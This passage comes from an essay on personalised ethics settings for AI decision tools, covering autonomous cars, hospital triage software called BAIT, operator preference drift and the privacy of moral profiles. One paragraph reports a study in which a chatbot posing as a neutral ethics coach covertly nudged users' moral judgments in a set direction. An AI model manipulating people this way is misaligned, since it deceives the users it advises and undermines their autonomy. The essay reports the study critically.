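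Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue that all autonomous cars should have the same mandatory ethics setting, which minimises harm to everybody. If passengers could choose their own settings, they expect that considerate passengers would notice selfish ones taking advantage of them and switch to selfish settings, until nobody was willing to make a sacrifice and more people died. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both mandatory and freely chosen settings. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means, and that a mandatory one does the same while also taking away the passenger's moral autonomy. He would give cars no rule for choosing one life over another.

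Hospitals can't follow Bracanović's advice, because some patient has to be seen first and even "first come, first served" is a rule. Gogoll and Müller's argument applies only in part, because triage doctors usually gain nothing from their own settings. It does apply to medics who favour their own unit. If all medics do this, soldiers in every unit lose the chance that another unit's medic will treat them according to need.

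The dial supports personal triage rules less than it may seem to, because Ames is nearly always choosing between strangers. Contissa and colleagues say that when only strangers are at risk, its setting should make no difference and the car should minimise deaths.

### Do BAIT's users feel in charge?

Yildiz also surveyed 11 people from Deloitte and two Dutch hospitals who had helped build BAIT models. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of about 3.85 to statements that BAIT respected various conditions of moral autonomy, and about 4.4 to statements that these conditions were important. The gap was statistically significant, but people more readily agree that something matters than that a particular product provides it. Only about a quarter of those invited replied, and one of the hospitals wasn't yet using its model. A co-founder of Councyl, which sells BAIT, co-supervised the thesis.

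The interviews are more informative. An intensive-care specialist felt no threat to his autonomy, but stressed that the model should only support decisions. The Deloitte staff worried about regular use, especially for automation, because they thought experts could only develop a feel for their industry by making decisions without a model. According to Yildiz, BAIT could do anything from suggesting an option to acting first and informing the user afterwards. We can't infer from favourable ratings of a support tool how people would feel about one that acts first.

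### When the operator's views change

Some people in the larger kidney study simplified their rules over time, either from fatigue or because they were working out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that software should follow the earlier answers in the first case and the later ones in the second. It is impossible to tell the two cases apart from choices alone, so the team recommends also asking people for their reasons.

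A hospital could also have Ames judge a few cases after a day off. If Ames again gives weight to the neglected features, the change probably came from fatigue. A change that came from reflection should remain after the day off, and Ames should be willing to say that some earlier decisions were wrong.

A change in someone's moral views may have a dubious source even if it lasts and the person gives sincere reasons for it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while nudging people's ratings of an immoral event in a set direction, without revealing the direction. Triage software could influence doctors without anyone intending it. Yildiz says BAIT can store users' decisions and learn from them, but if doctors decide after seeing its advice, the model will partly be learning from its own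 output. A hospital can avoid this by updating a rule only from cases that the doctor judged before seeing any advice.

The later judgment should normally take priority, because Ames will have to answer for tomorrow's queue and shouldn't have to defend abandoned views. But at four in the morning, Ames may well want the rule chosen the previous afternoon. It makes more sense to prefer the judgment Ames made when rested, informed and free from pressure, and to follow the later one only if it was made under equally good conditions. Deciding which conditions are good is itself a value judgment, and Harsanyi's proposal has the same difficulty. For people whose answers keep shifting, Keswani and colleagues suggest either presenting more cases until their views settle, or using their current answers while pointing out the inconsistencies.

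### Moral profiles in the personnel file

A personal assistant requires a record of its user's values, and employers could use that record for other purposes. Cohn and colleagues gave participants psychological tests of traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules, and shared the resulting profiles with the team that adjusted the AI systems. These profiles were made for research, but a manager might want to use similar ones when deciding on promotions. The Deloitte interviewees had already noticed that BAIT could help identify opportunism among their experts and track how "rationally" they decided, meaning how closely they followed the agreed criteria instead of gut feeling.

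Such a profile could easily be unfair. Ames's eight ratings left it unclear whether Ames cared about blame at all, so a manager who called Ames judgmental might be reacting to noise. Staff who expect the profile to affect their careers will also give the answers they think management wants, and the software will copy those answers.

*AI YOU Town* (2026), which describes a prototype for digital twins of people, lists safeguards that would also suit a hospital. Real users would have to give explicit consent, and could inspect, correct and delete what the system had inferred about them. The system would treat those inferences as uncertain, and nobody could use the twin to make high-stakes decisions about its owner. Consent means little if staff could lose their jobs for refusing, so they would need to be able to choose a common rule without penalty.

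Privacy also conflicts with the search for prejudice, because auditors can't check a rule they aren't allowed to see. A reasonable compromise is to let auditors see the rule in use, since it affects patients, and to keep the doctor's test answers and rejected drafts from the employer. A peer average needs less protection, because the hospital can delete the names once it has fitted the model. In a department of ten, though, colleagues may still guess who the three dissenters are.
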